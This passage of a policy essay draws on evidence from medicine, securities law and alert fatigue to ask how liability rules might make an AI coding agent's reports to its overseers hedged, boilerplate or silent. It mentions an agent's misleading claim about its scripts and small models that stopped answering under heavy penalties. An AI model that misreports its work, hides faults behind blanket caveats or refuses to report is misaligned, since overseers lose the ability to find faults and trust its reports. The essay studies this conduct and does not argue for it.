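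Patients still partly choose where to go, however. If the sickest active-duty patients went to civilian hospitals, military hospitals would look cheaper for a reason unrelated to lawsuits. The researchers therefore also used the closure of base hospitals, which moved patients for reasons unrelated to their health. Fifteen closed during the period. According to the study's appendix, a closure made patients who had lived within 40 miles of a base hospital 23% less likely to receive inpatient care at any military hospital. Treatment of active-duty patients in the affected areas then became about 3 to 4% more intensive relative to that of other patients.

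Both approaches produced an estimate that immunity reduces inpatient spending by about 5%. The effect was concentrated in diagnosis. *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018), a summary by the National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that patients who could not sue received 22% less diagnostic testing. Frakes and Gruber also repeated the analysis on conditions that patients can't easily postpone, which they identified by how often people were admitted at weekends. For these conditions, the estimated reduction in spending was 1.6 to 4.3%, depending on the method.

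The researchers found no evidence that patients without the right to sue had worse outcomes, including deaths and unplanned returns to hospital, but they don't regard the results as conclusive. About 0.5% of patients in the sample died within 90 days, and a small rise in such a rare outcome is hard to detect.

Two features of the military limit how far the estimate applies elsewhere. Military doctors are more likely to be salaried, so they may gain nothing from an extra test, whereas a doctor paid for each service gains income as well as legal protection. Service members are also healthier than the general population, and nobody knows whether good health makes defensive care more or less likely. The paper describes its evidence as "suggestive". The Department of Defense now runs a compensation scheme for malpractice, but service members still cannot sue, according to the Congressional Research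 Service's *Military Medical Malpractice and the Feres Doctrine* (2023).

The 5% figure is compatible with the 93% in the Pennsylvania survey, because nearly every doctor can order a few unnecessary tests without adding much to total spending. But a reader of the surveys alone would have expected a much larger effect.

### When liability leads to less treatment

Frakes and Gruber then found the opposite pattern in childbirth. *Defensive Medicine and Obstetric Practices* (2020) used the same immunity rule and closures, and also compared births to the same mother under different liability rules. Doctors who could not be sued performed more caesareans, about 4% more according to MIT News, again with no measurable harm to patients.

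Gruber's explanation is that doctors sometimes worry about "errors of commission", harm they cause by acting. A caesarean is major surgery, and if it goes wrong the injury is easy to trace to the surgeon. Missing a tumour is an error of omission, a harm from failing to act, so an extra scan protects the doctor. Liability would then push doctors away from whichever choice they are more likely to be blamed for.

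*Behavioural factors associated with fear of litigation* (2023) reviews research on childbirth and describes the results as mixed. In one American study, 17.2% of clinicians who had been sued recommended a caesarean, compared with 11.3% of those who had not. Another found that a lawsuit had only a modest effect on the caesarean rates of the obstetrician who was sued and of colleagues at the same hospital. Obstetricians can be sued for operating too late as well as for operating badly, so it isn't obvious whether operating is legally safer.

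The coding agent's safer choice likewise depends on whether a rule punishes only false statements or also a failure to mention a fault. The medical evidence supports the prediction that liability shifts behaviour towards the option that attracts less blame, but we can't tell from it which option that will be under a rule nobody has written yet.

### Smaller penalties changed little

Many US states cap the damages malpractice victims can receive. If the size of awards drove defensive medicine, the caps should have reduced it. In 2009 the Congressional Budget Office, which advises Congress on costs, projected that aggressive liability reforms would reduce defensive medicine, but that this would save only 0.3% of health spending, as RevCycleIntelligence reports. Paik, Black and Hyman (2017), in *Damage Caps and Defensive Medicine, Revisited*, studied nine states that adopted caps between 2002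 and 2005. Afterwards, Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, spent no less on hospital care in those states and about 4% more on doctors' services.

Changing the standard of fault had little effect either. Texas, Georgia and South Carolina passed laws that made emergency doctors liable only for gross negligence, which is far harder to prove than ordinary carelessness. Waxman and colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2014 that doctors in all three states ordered advanced scans and admitted patients as often as before. Charges per visit fell by 3.6% in Georgia but did not fall in the other two states.

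States often change their laws because claims are rising, and whatever caused the rise may also affect how doctors treat patients. This makes it hard to isolate the law's effect in studies of legal reform, a problem the military study mostly avoids.

Still, full immunity could plausibly change doctors' behaviour where a cap would not, because a cap only limits what a victim receives. The doctor can still be accused, spend years on the case and lose a reputation. Doctors also overestimate the risk of being sued. In 2002, radiologists who read mammograms put their chance of being sued in the next five years at 41%, but only 8% reported a claim in the previous five, according to DOTmed's *Radiologists Overestimate Their Overall Risk of Malpractice Lawsuits in Breast Imaging*. In 2006 the figures were 35% and 10%.

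Much of the fear comes from other people's lawsuits. In *Medical Malpractice Stress Syndrome, Malpractice-Related Anxiety, and Defensive Medicine Practices* (2026), a survey of emergency physicians in Türkiye, 83% of those with a colleague who had been sued said they had reconsidered a medical decision because of possible litigation, compared with 54% of the rest. These are self-reports, with the weaknesses already described, but a developer could react similarly to a rival's punishment. If the developer fears a public finding that its model deceived a regulator more than it fears the fine, lowering the fine will do little to make its agent more forthcoming.

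### What radiologists write

A radiologist's report is much more like an AI report than medical treatment is. The radiologist examines a scan and writes a report for the doctor who requested it. That doctor usually relies on the report to decide what to do next, much as the engineer relies on the agent's reply to decide whether to read the code.

Radiologists have argued about hedging for over a century. McCoubrie (2026), in *The rules of actionable reporting*, distinguishes it from properly expressing uncertainty and adopts an older definition, "an evasive statement to avoid the risk of commitment". In one case reported in Radiology Today, a 53-year-old man had a chest X-ray before starting a job. The radiologist wrote that a faint shadow in his right lung was "probably an artifact, but if indicated, a repeat view is suggested". The man had no further X-ray for two years, and by then he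 had lung cancer. In another case, the report on a woman's stomach mentioned an "irregularity" but gave no likely cause or next step. An examination ten months later revealed a large lesion. Both cases ended badly, so they don't show how often hedging does harm.

Fear of lawsuits is one of several causes of hedging. *Improved Diagnostic Confidence Imparted by Radiologists in Radiology Reports* (2024) lists it alongside real diagnostic uncertainty, difficult images and a wish to soften bad news. University of Chicago researchers measured another cause. In more than 44,000 reports, radiologists hedged more when the requesting doctor had given no meaningful reason for the scan, according to AuntMinnie's *Lack of exam reason increases radiologist hedging*. Similarly, an engineer who asks the agent whether "everything is fine" may get a vaguer answer than one who asks whether the copying alarm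 still sounds, even without legal pressure.

It is doubtful that hedging protects radiologists from liability. McCoubrie writes that there is evidence it doesn't, citing Mezrich's *Hiding in the Hedges* (2019). That paper is an overview of malpractice law with tips for radiologists, so the claim probably rests more on legal reasoning than on a count of verdicts. If the claim is right, radiologists hedge because they mistakenly believe it is safer. A developer could make the same mistake about caveats in AI reports, at least until adjudicators had decided enough cases to show how they treat them.

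McCoubrie also reports that requesting doctors fail to follow 20 to 50% of radiologists' recommendations, and that they are more likely to follow one stated in absolute terms than one stated conditionally. In one survey, half of them believed that if a report didn't mention a feature, the radiologist might not have looked at it.

Fear of lawsuits leads some radiologists to say more. McCoubrie describes some who flag every abnormality, alert several people and recommend further investigation "just in case", which can teach readers to ignore alerts. AuntMinnie's *Study delineates radiologist risk for malpractice claims* covers 3,231 claims against American radiologists, more than half of which alleged a failure to diagnose, so mentioning every faint shadow guards against the most common accusation. Pathologists, who examine tissue samples, may do the same. One study in the review of overtesting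 found that those worried about litigation were readier to label a tumour indeterminate or malignant.

### Mammograms and malpractice worries

Researchers studying mammography came closest to connecting fear of lawsuits with the content of reports. A radiologist who sees something doubtful on a routine mammogram calls the woman back for further tests, so the share of women called back, known as the recall rate, measures how often radiologists decline to give an all-clear.

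Joann Elmore and colleagues surveyed 124 radiologists who read mammograms. Three in four said worries about malpractice had led them to recommend more follow-up mammograms or ultrasound scans, and half said the same of biopsies, according to *Concerns about medical malpractice suits may lead to more diagnostic mammograms*, a summary by the US health research agency AHRQ. One in three had considered giving up mammography altogether.

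The researchers then linked the survey answers to records of the same radiologists' work. They found no direct association between stated concern about lawsuits and performance, Elmore explained in AuntMinnie's *Breast rads believe malpractice fears prompt more recalls*. The radiologists also believed that fear of lawsuits influenced their peers more than themselves.

This result is weaker than it looks, because most of the radiologists had high recall rates and their answers bunched at the worried end of a five-point scale. If nearly all of them are worried and recall too many women, comparing them with one another won't reveal an effect of fear even if there is one. A stronger test would compare radiologists who can be sued with radiologists who cannot, as Frakes and Gruber did for treatment. Military hospital records might allow this, since the same radiologist may report on scans of both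 service members and dependants. None of the studies described here made that comparison, so the evidence that liability changes treatment is much better than the evidence that it changes wording.

### How an AI developer differs from a doctor

Doctors are liable only for negligence. They practise defensive medicine partly because they can't be sure what a court will consider proper care, and an extra test or a longer note helps show that they took it. Under a strict rule, proof of care is no defence, so an AI developer would have less reason to make its agent document everything and more reason to make it decline. The evidence from medicine, where doctors add tests and notes more often than they avoid risky patients or procedures, may therefore understate the risk of silence. There is some support for this in China, where the supreme court shifted the burden of proof in malpractice cases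 from patients to medical providers in 2002. *The social justice dilemma of liability allocation in medical damage* (2026) says that some hospitals turned to defensive medicine under the resulting pressure, but it describes excessive treatment, not refusals.

Most American and British doctors have insurers or similar bodies that pay when they lose a case. In *The practice of defensive medicine among hospital doctors in the United Kingdom*, 78% of the 204 doctors surveyed reported practising defensively, although 90% had such cover, so doctors evidently fear more than losing money. A developer that pays its own fines has a stronger financial motive than an insured doctor, which suggests a larger effect. But California's maximum fine of $1 million is trivial to the largest AI companies, and a company doesn't feel the personal distress that a lawsuit may cause a doctor. The medical evidence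 may therefore underestimate the effect on AI developers, depending mainly on the size of the fine.

An unnecessary scan takes staff, equipment and money, while adding a hedge takes almost none of these. Defensive wording could therefore spread much further than defensive testing, so the 5% found in military hospitals is not a reliable estimate of how many AI reports would become vague. But patients rarely object to an extra test and often ask for one, whereas an AI company's customers quickly notice when its agent stops giving straight answers, which could limit the spread.

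Each doctor decides separately how defensive to be, and professional pride and concern for the patient hold many of them back. Doctors who request scans can also learn which radiologists write clearly. A developer, by contrast, can change every report its agent writes with one round of training, and an engineer who uses only that agent cannot turn to a less defensive one. Some small models stopped answering altogether under a heavy penalty, whereas the doctors in these studies changed their behaviour by a few per cent.

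The same control makes the damage easier to find and undo. In an afternoon, a developer can ask its agent a thousand questions with known answers and count the hedges, then retrain it if there are too many. Hospitals have to persuade radiologists one at a time. In the 2024 study of radiologists' wording, reports became more confident after teaching sessions on how to write them, but a hospital has to repeat the sessions as staff change.

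## What happens when a warning protects the speaker?

Hedging probably doesn't protect a radiologist in court. American companies have firmer protection when they publish forecasts, because a federal statute shields many mistaken forecasts that carry a suitable warning. Judges have applied the statute since the 1990s, so researchers can study which warnings judges accept and how companies respond.

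### The safe harbour for forecasts

When a company misses its forecast and its shares fall, shareholders may sue, claiming that the forecast misled them. In 1995, after hearing concerns that these lawsuits discouraged managers from publishing useful forecasts, the US Congress passed the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act. The Act created a safe harbour, which protects a speaker from liability if certain conditions are met. It covers forward-looking statements, such as a prediction of next year's profits, but not statements about the present or past.

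*Recent Cases Clarify When Risk Disclosures Trigger Liability*, by the law firm Katten, describes three ways a forecast can qualify for protection. The forecast may be immaterial, meaning too minor to matter to investors. The company may not have known that it was false or misleading. Or the company may have labelled it as forward-looking and included "meaningful" warnings about what could go wrong. Warnings are especially useful to companies because judges usually dismiss lawsuits over such forecasts early, without asking what the managers knew. A company that argues its managers didn't know the forecast was false or misleading may first have to go through discovery, the expensive stage at which each side hands over documents.

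Read literally, the safe harbour's warning route protects a forecast even if the managers did not believe it, as long as the warning was good enough. The honesty test would count that forecast as deceptive.

Congress did not define "meaningful", but the statute requires a warning to identify important factors that could make the results differ from the forecast. A congressional report published with the act adds that boilerplate, meaning stock wording that would fit almost any company, is not enough. "Our only factory is in a region that floods" is specific to the company in a way that "Unforeseen events may affect our results" is not. Since 2005 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates listed companies, has required them to list their main risks in their annual reports and told them to be concise and specific. Companies now rely on these lists for much of the cautionary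 language that the safe harbour requires.

A safe harbour limited to forecasts would do little to protect the coding agent. It would cover "the check will keep working after tonight's update" but not "the check still runs", which is a statement about the present. Most of the engineer's questions are about what the agent has already done, so a rule-maker who wanted to protect its answers would have to extend the safe harbour to statements of fact.

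### Which warnings judges accept

*Are Lengthy and Boilerplate Risk Factor Disclosures Inadequate?* (2018), a working paper by the accounting researchers Cazier, McMullin and Treu, compares judges' rulings with what Congress asked for. It covers more than 500 judicial opinions from 1996 to 2015 on requests to dismiss lawsuits over forecasts. In 409 of them, the judge ruled explicitly on the company's warnings, accepting them in 264 and rejecting them in 145. The table shows the main reasons the judges gave, and some gave more than one.

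| Reason for accepting the warnings | Opinions | Reason for rejecting the warnings | Opinions |
|---|---|---|---|
| They told investors of risks that could change the results | 94 | They left out a material risk | 51 |
| They were specific to the company | 57 | They left out facts and so were misleading | 46 |
| They included the risk that came true | 56 | No warning accompanied the forecast | 35 |
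| No clear reason | 47 | They were vague or boilerplate | 35 |
| They were long or numerous | 30 | They presented a current problem as a mere risk | 20 |

Judges often praised specific warnings and sometimes rejected vague ones, as Congress had intended. But they rejected warnings more often for omitting something than for being vague, and a company can guard against omissions by writing longer, broader warnings.

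To test whether this worked, the researchers took 144 lawsuits filed from 2006 onwards and examined the warnings in each company's annual reports. They measured length by word count, and vagueness with software that finds names of people, organisations and places, as well as dates, percentages and sums of money. A text with fewer of these per word counted as vaguer. They compared both figures with those of the company's closest competitor, so that a company would not seem long-winded merely because its business was complicated.

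Vaguer and longer warnings were rejected less often. A company at the 75th percentile for vagueness was 13.7 percentage points less likely to have its warnings rejected than one at the 25th percentile. The same difference in length lowered the probability by 7.6 points. The result for vagueness held firmly after the researchers controlled for the warnings' subjects, but the result for length became only marginally significant.

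The researchers' estimates for the whole period imply that a rejection cut the odds of a lawsuit being dismissed to about one-seventh of what they would otherwise have been.

A vague warning can protect the coding agent better than a specific one. Suppose the agent reports that the check will keep working but warns, "I could not open the settings file, which may switch the check off." The engineer knows exactly what to inspect, but if the check later fails because a security certificate expired, the agent's warning did not mention the cause. The warning "Configuration, dependencies and other factors may affect monitoring" gives the engineer almost no information, but it protects the agent better because it covers the settings file, the certificate and nearly everything else.

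Cazier and colleagues caution that the relationship may not be causal, since companies that write long, general warnings may also write warnings that are better in some way the software cannot detect. The sample also contains only companies that shareholders sued, so it leaves out any case where a precise warning persuaded shareholders not to sue. The evidence therefore concerns only what helps a company once it is in court. The sample of 144 lawsuits is also small for a comparison with so many controls.

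### How accepted wording spreads

The SEC reviews every listed company's reports at least once every three years and writes to the company if it finds something wrong. Cazier and colleagues examined about 33,700 annual reports, of which about 5% drew a letter about risk warnings. Companies were less likely to receive one if their warnings were more standardised, meaning that a larger share consisted of sentences full of phrases common in their industry. A company at the 75th percentile for standardisation was about 0.5 percentage points less likely to receive a letter than one at the 25th. The researchers call this difference modest, as it is roughly a tenth of the average chance of receiving a letter.

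Standard wording helped if it was common in the company's own industry, but phrases common across all industries made no difference. The researchers suggest that SEC staff, who specialise by industry, come to treat their industry's usual wording as the benchmark for an adequate warning.

In a random sample of 200 letters, the staff most often asked for greater specificity (84 times). They asked companies to add a risk 57 times and to remove one only 7 times. A company that read these letters would learn that leaving out a warning is much more likely to cause trouble than including an extra one.

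In 13 of the opinions, judges encouraged copying more directly, by accepting a warning partly because it resembled one that an earlier court had approved. One court noted that a company's warning was "virtually identical" to wording accepted in previous cases. In the published version of the study, Cazier, McMullin and Treu (2021) found that once a judge had accepted a company's wording, others in its industry borrowed it more often. Court rulings on warnings also led companies in the same industry to lengthen their own warnings.

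Large accounting firms help the wording spread. A director at one of the four largest told the researchers that the firm keeps a database of clients' risk warnings and of SEC letters, and uses it to estimate how likely a client's text is to draw a complaint.

Companies also copy warnings without a court ruling to prompt them. Choi, Gulati, Liu and Pritchard studied what 3,000 companies wrote about the risks of Covid-19 between 2020 and 2023. They found "follow the leader" copying of the first warnings, which produced a great deal of boilerplate, according to Allen Matkins' *Boilerplate Risk Factors*. The SEC changed its rules in 2020 partly to shorten the risk sections of annual reports. In large companies' reports, these sections still grew for a few years before their length levelled off in 2023, according to *Risk Factor Length Still Not Decreasing but Holding Stable* (2023), based on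 an analysis of 440 companies.

Boilerplate seems to cost companies more than it saves them. *Boilerplate and the Impact of Disclosure in Securities Dealmaking* (2019) analysed the documents that companies published when they first sold shares to the public between 1996 and 2015. Each additional 10% of boilerplate was associated with about $65,000 less in legal fees, but also with $5 million to $6 million less raised from investors, who had less information. Companies with more to hide may use more boilerplate, which would explain part of the difference. The savings in legal fees also don't include the value of winning a later lawsuit.

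Investors pay less for shares in a company that gives vague warnings, but a regulator who receives vague AI reports has no price to lower. Accepted wording could also spread faster among AI systems than among companies, because a developer can retrain its agent within weeks, while lawyers revise a company's warnings only about once a year.

### When protection leads companies to say more

The safe harbour leads to boilerplate warnings, but it also encourages companies to make forecasts, and the evidence on that effect is more favourable.

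Huang, Shen and Zang (2018), in *The Unintended Benefit of the Risk Factor Mandate of 2005*, compared two groups of companies before and after the SEC made risk warnings compulsory. Some companies had already been publishing warnings voluntarily, so the requirement changed little for them. The others had to start, which incidentally gave them the cautionary language that the safe harbour requires. If the second group's behaviour changed more than the first's, the new protection was a likely reason.

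The companies that had not published warnings before became more willing than the others to make qualitative forward-looking statements, especially positive ones such as "we expect demand to grow". The effect was larger where managers saw more benefit in the safe harbour's protection. Outsiders also became better informed about these companies, partly because of the warnings and partly because of the additional statements.

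The penalty formula predicts this result, because more claims are worth stating when a caveat is easy to add. Protection can therefore make speakers more candid, though the new statements were general remarks without numbers, and most were optimistic. A manager who says more about good prospects under legal protection isn't necessarily telling investors more about bad ones.

These findings are compatible with those of Cazier and colleagues, because one study is about forecasts and the other is about the warnings attached to them. An American-style safe harbour seems to increase the number of forecasts but make the warnings less useful. Under a similar rule, the coding agent might tell the engineer more often that the check will keep working, but attach the same blanket caveat each time.

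### Liability for speaking and liability for silence

If fear of lawsuits silences companies, those that face fewer lawsuits should forecast more. A 2002 study by Baginski, Hassell and Kimbrough in *The Accounting Review* supports this. It compared companies in the United States with companies in Canada, where business conditions are similar but shareholders sue less. Canadian managers published forecasts more often, and their forecasts were more precise and longer-term.

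A later study by Houston, Lin, Liu and Wei found the opposite. It examined a 1999 ruling by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states. The ruling required shareholders suing there to plead facts suggesting that a company had been "deliberately reckless", while plain recklessness was enough elsewhere. The number of shareholder class actions then fell 50% more in the Ninth Circuit than in other regions.

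The researchers matched 467 companies in those states with 467 similar companies elsewhere. Before the ruling, the two groups had published earnings forecasts about equally often. Afterwards, the western companies were about 6% less likely to publish at least one in a year. Three years after the ruling, they averaged 2.5 forecasts a year, compared with 3.5 elsewhere, according to the American Accounting Association's *Company lawsuit risk may be disagreeable to its execs but benefits investors* (2019).

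In 2007 the Supreme Court set a more uniform standard, which removed much of the western companies' advantage, and they became more likely to forecast again. Forecasts became less common among Nevada companies after a 2001 change in state law reduced their risk of lawsuits. A separate study found that a 2010 Supreme Court decision barring suits by people who had bought shares on foreign exchanges reduced forecasting most among companies with a large proportion of their share trading abroad.

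These results are stronger evidence about cause than the Canadian comparison, because the two countries differ in more than their courts. They were also consistent across four changes in the law, one of which was a reversal. But Baginski and colleagues could still be right, because shareholders can sue a company either for saying something false or for failing to tell them something important. Houston and colleagues point out that the first threat discourages forecasts and the second encourages them.

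The same change in the law can encourage a company to announce bad news or to keep quiet, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose announcing the news early costs the company 4 units, for instance because customers leave sooner, plus an average of 2 in lawsuits over the announcement. Keeping quiet costs it 8 in lawsuits over the concealment.

| Legal change | Cost of announcing | Cost of silence | Better choice |
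|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 + 2 = 6 | 8 | Announce |
| A ruling halves the cost of all lawsuits | 4 + 1 = 5 | 4 | Stay silent |
| A safe harbour halves only the cost of lawsuits over announcements | 4 + 1 = 5 | 8 | Announce |

Now suppose the company has good news instead. Publishing a forecast would gain it 3 units by raising its share price, but lawsuits over a missed forecast would cost it 4 on average. Nobody sues a company for hiding good news, so it stays silent. If a ruling halves the cost of lawsuits to 2, the company publishes the forecast.

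Fewer lawsuits can therefore lead to less bad news and more good news, and the overall number of forecasts depends on which effect is larger. This fits the Canadian study, in which American managers were relatively more likely to forecast when earnings were falling and Canadian managers when earnings were rising. It also fits the increase in mostly positive statements that Huang and colleagues found, because the safe harbour reduced the risk of speaking but not the risk of staying silent.

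In 2024, however, the US Supreme Court held in *Macquarie v. Moab* that pure silence does not breach the main rule against misleading investors. An omission breaches it only if it makes something the company said misleading. Shareholders who accuse a company of hiding bad news therefore usually need to point to an earlier, more optimistic statement.

A rule on AI reports built the same way would prohibit the coding agent's misleading claim about its diagnostic scripts, but not silence about them. Most strict rules proposed for AI also don't require a system to volunteer information. They would create the kind of liability that discourages forecasts without the kind that encourages them. The fall in forecasts after the 1999 ruling is therefore poor evidence that strict AI rules would make systems more forthcoming.

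### Disclaimers on AI output

Chatbot makers already attach warnings to their products. OpenAI warns in its terms of use that output "may not always be accurate", and Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and xAI use similar language. ICLE, an American research centre in law and economics, documents these warnings in comments to a federal regulator. Each is a blanket caveat that applies equally to a multiplication and a legal citation.

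In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a trial court in the US state of Georgia gave weight to such warnings. Frederick Riehl, a journalist, asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit involving a gun-rights group. ChatGPT falsely replied that the suit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling the group's money. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation, and in May 2025 the court ruled for the company without a full trial.

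The court ruled for OpenAI partly because a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the reply as a statement of fact. It relied on OpenAI's general warnings that ChatGPT could give false information, but also considered the conversation itself, in which ChatGPT had told Riehl that it could not open the document he had linked to. Riehl knew from experience that ChatGPT made things up, soon established that the accusation was false and never published it. The court separately found no evidence that OpenAI had been careless, and no damage to Walters.

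Much besides the general warning therefore helped OpenAI. It is unclear whether the warning would have protected the company if a less experienced reader had believed and repeated the accusation, and one state trial court's ruling does not bind other courts. The court's reasoning resembles the effect test, since it considered what a reader would conclude from the reply and the warnings together. Under the truth test, the same reply would be a breach no matter how many warnings surrounded it.

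The EU's AI Act bans systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm. The European Commission's guidelines on prohibited practices, published in February 2025, indicate that a chatbot's unintended falsehoods generally fall outside this ban, particularly if the provider has properly informed users about the system's limitations. Although the guidelines are not binding, they give providers a reason to publish a general statement of limitations, but no comparable reason to make their systems flag doubtful answers.

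### The FTC's proposal on undisclosed steering

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has proposed an approach in which disclosure plays an even larger part. The FTC enforces a ban on deceptive business practices, which covers statements, omissions and practices likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their decisions. In July 2026 it published the *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) for comment. Its commissioners had approved the notice by 2 votes to 0 (FTC, 2026). President Trump had ordered the agency in December 2025 to issue a statement of this kind.

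The argument is that AI companies advertise their systems as tools that try to give accurate and useful answers, and consumers rely on that. A company may therefore be deceiving consumers if it secretly trains its system to put another goal ahead of accuracy. But according to PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026), the proposal does not treat wrong answers that result from a model's technical limits as unlawful in themselves.

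The FTC's main target is ideological steering. Its leading example is Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, which it fears will lead companies to distort accurate answers. But its theory is broader. Inside Privacy (2026), a law firm's blog, lists changing outputs to avoid liability under certain state laws among the practices that could raise concerns. In comments on the proposal, Sayyed (2026) endorses the principle that a company's motive is irrelevant to whether it has deceived anyone.

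A developer that trained its model to give vaguer answers because a state law penalised false ones could therefore have a problem with the FTC. The model's answers would serve the developer's goal of staying out of court, which customers did not ask for and would not expect. Nobody has tested whether the proposal applies this way, and PPC Land notes that it does not define where routine safety training ends and prohibited steering begins. The proposal would apply to models sold to consumers, but not obviously to the coding agent, which works inside the company that made it.

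Under the FTC's proposed policy, a company may avoid deception by making clear that it is prioritising objectives other than those consumers requested or would expect, according to the FTC summary reproduced in Compliance Alliance's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Ideological Manipulation* (2026) calls this a safe harbour, but one that is hard to qualify for. A sentence buried in the terms of service would not be enough. According to PPC Land, a single notice that later disappears into the fine print probably would not be either, and the disclosure must be more prominent and persistent the further the system departs from what people expect.

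These conditions are stricter than those judges have applied to company forecasts, but they concern how visible the notice is and whether it corrects consumers' general expectations. A notice beside every reply that reads "This assistant may soften or withhold answers for legal reasons" could meet them. A reader would then know that the company sometimes softens answers, but not whether it had softened the answer on the screen.

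ICLE criticizes the proposal, arguing that companies' explicit warnings about errors leave little basis for claiming that consumers expect perfect accuracy, and that an overbroad approach to deception could encourage AI providers to offer consumers less information. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF (2026), three advocacy groups, asked the FTC to withdraw the proposal. They compare it to a rule that would make a newspaper either change its editorial practices or carry a prominent disclaimer that a government agency would judge for adequacy. They argue that requiring a disclaimer adds to the free-speech problem.

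Comments closed on July 31, 2026, and at the end of August the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, still listed the document as a proposal with no effective date. Even a final version would set out for companies how the FTC intends to apply the existing ban on deception, without creating new legal duties. Courts would still decide whether a company that had disclosed its steering in general terms had deceived anyone.

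## What would overseers lose if AI reports became hedged or silent?

Overseers use reports mainly to decide where to look, so what they would lose depends on whether hedged or missing reports still point them towards the problems.

Suppose the coding agent makes 200 changes in a month and reports on each one. Ten of the changes contain a serious fault, and the engineer has time to inspect 20 by hand. The table uses invented numbers to compare three ways the agent might report.

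| What the agent does | What the engineer inspects | Faults found on average |
|---|---|---|
| Flags 15 changes, 8 of them faulty | The 15 flagged changes and 5 others | About 8 |
| Declines to report on 60 changes, 9 of them faulty | 20 of the 60 | 3 |
| Attaches the same caveat to all 200 | 20 at random | 1 |

The blanket caveat doesn't help the engineer, who would also inspect 20 changes at random and find one fault with no reports at all. With the caveat, every change still has a 5% chance of being faulty. Refusals help because the agent makes them selectively. A change that the agent declines to discuss has a 15% chance of being faulty, while the other 140 changes contain only one fault, so each has a chance below 1%.

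With selective refusal, the engineer mainly loses time. Given time for 60 inspections, they would find nine faults by working through the refusals, slightly more than the 8.5 they would find by inspecting the 15 flagged changes and 45 others. With the blanket caveat, they would still find only three.

This advantage shrinks as the agent refuses more often. If a heavy penalty leads it to decline to answer on 150 changes, including all ten faulty ones, 20 inspections find an average of 1.3 faults. If it declines on all 200, they find an average of one. The small models that stopped answering under heavy penalties had reached that point.

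The example also assumes that the engineer reads every flag and acts on it. People who receive large numbers of warnings often do neither.

### Warnings in bulk

Warning lists on American drug labels can be very long. Jon Duke of the Regenstrief Institute and colleagues used software to count the side effects on 5,602 labels, according to Psychiatric News' *Drug Labels Suffering From Information Overload*. The median label listed 49, the mean was about 70, and one label listed 525. Labels for newer drugs listed more than those for older ones. The Food and Drug Administration had issued guidance in 2006 against exhaustive lists of minor side effects, but the researchers found no sign that overwarning had declined.

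A count of warnings doesn't show how readers respond to them. In the focus groups described in *Patient information leaflets*, many people decided whether to read a leaflet by how it looked, and fear was the most commonly reported reaction. Most wanted leaflets to list only common or very common side effects, meaning those that affect at least 1 user in 100. An overseer also needs warnings about rare faults, because the most important warning may concern a fault that occurs once in 10,000 changes.

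Hospital computer systems provide better evidence, because they record what a doctor did after each warning. When a doctor prescribes a drug, the system may warn of an allergy or a dangerous combination, and the doctor can override the warning. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies, in which doctors overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of warnings. Many overrides were sensible, for instance because the patient had already tolerated the drug, and reviewers judged between 29.4% and 100% of overrides appropriate, depending on the study. But all five studies that looked at the consequences of inappropriate overrides reported more harm from drugs.

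Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, tested two explanations for alert fatigue. One is that people stop responding to an alert after seeing it for months, and the other is that they receive so many alerts, including uninformative ones, that they can't pick out those that matter. The researchers used the records of 112 doctors and nurse practitioners at clinics in and around New York, who typically received more than 4,000 reminders about recommended care and about 1,000 drug alerts a year.

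Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any given reminder for each additional reminder per appointment, and 10% less likely for each five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient. Acceptance of six newly introduced reminders did not decline over time, so the results support the second explanation. Clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of the drug alerts. The researchers compared different clinicians and adjusted for how ill their patients were, but clinicians who receive many reminders may differ in other ways.

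If engineers respond similarly, blanket caveats would do damage even before anyone tired of them. They would also make engineers less likely to act on the few warnings that mattered.

Clinicians pay more attention to alerts that tell them something specific. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* describes a system that warned clinicians when a patient's genes affected how the body processed certain painkillers. Clinicians accepted 1,479 of 2,361 alerts (63%). They accepted 40% of alerts for patients who had taken such painkillers before and 96% for patients who had not. A clinician who already knew that the patient had tolerated the drug learned less from the alert.

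Consumers also receive many warnings because lawmakers require companies to disclose information. *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (Ben-Shahar and Schneider, 2010) surveyed research on loan terms, medical consent forms and contracts, and concluded that such disclosures regularly fail to improve people's decisions. Ben-Shahar and Schneider argue that the technique inherently fails because it works only if lawmakers, companies and readers each do many difficult things well. In *More Than You Wanted to Know*, a summary of their later book, Ben-Shahar (2014) wrote that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good".

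In *TMI?*, a review of the book, Bubb (2015) accepts much of its diagnosis. A typical mortgage closing involves 49 disclosure documents, and each additional disclosure reduces people's attention to earlier ones. But Bubb disagrees that lawmakers should abandon mandatory disclosure, and calls for tests of which disclosures work. A single score or grade might help where a long text does not. Ben-Shahar and Schneider reply that complicated choices can't be simplified in this way. For example, a borrower who knows only a loan's annual percentage rate doesn't know what it would cost to repay the loan early.

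That argument concerns inexperienced people making unfamiliar decisions, such as choosing a first mortgage. Auditors and engineers, by contrast, can learn over time what a particular system's wording means. But even experts can't learn anything from wording that never varies.

### Banks that report everything

US banks must report suspicious transactions to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a federal agency that passes the reports to investigators. Regulators fine banks for failing to report money laundering but not for reporting innocent customers. *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (Takáts, 2006) models how banks respond as the fines rise.

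A bank checks each transaction and concludes that it looks either suspicious or clean. Let β be the probability that a clean-looking transaction is in fact money laundering, I the probability that the government uncovers the truth about an unreported transaction, F the fine, and c the cost of filing a report. The bank does better to report even clean-looking transactions when

$$\beta I F > c$$

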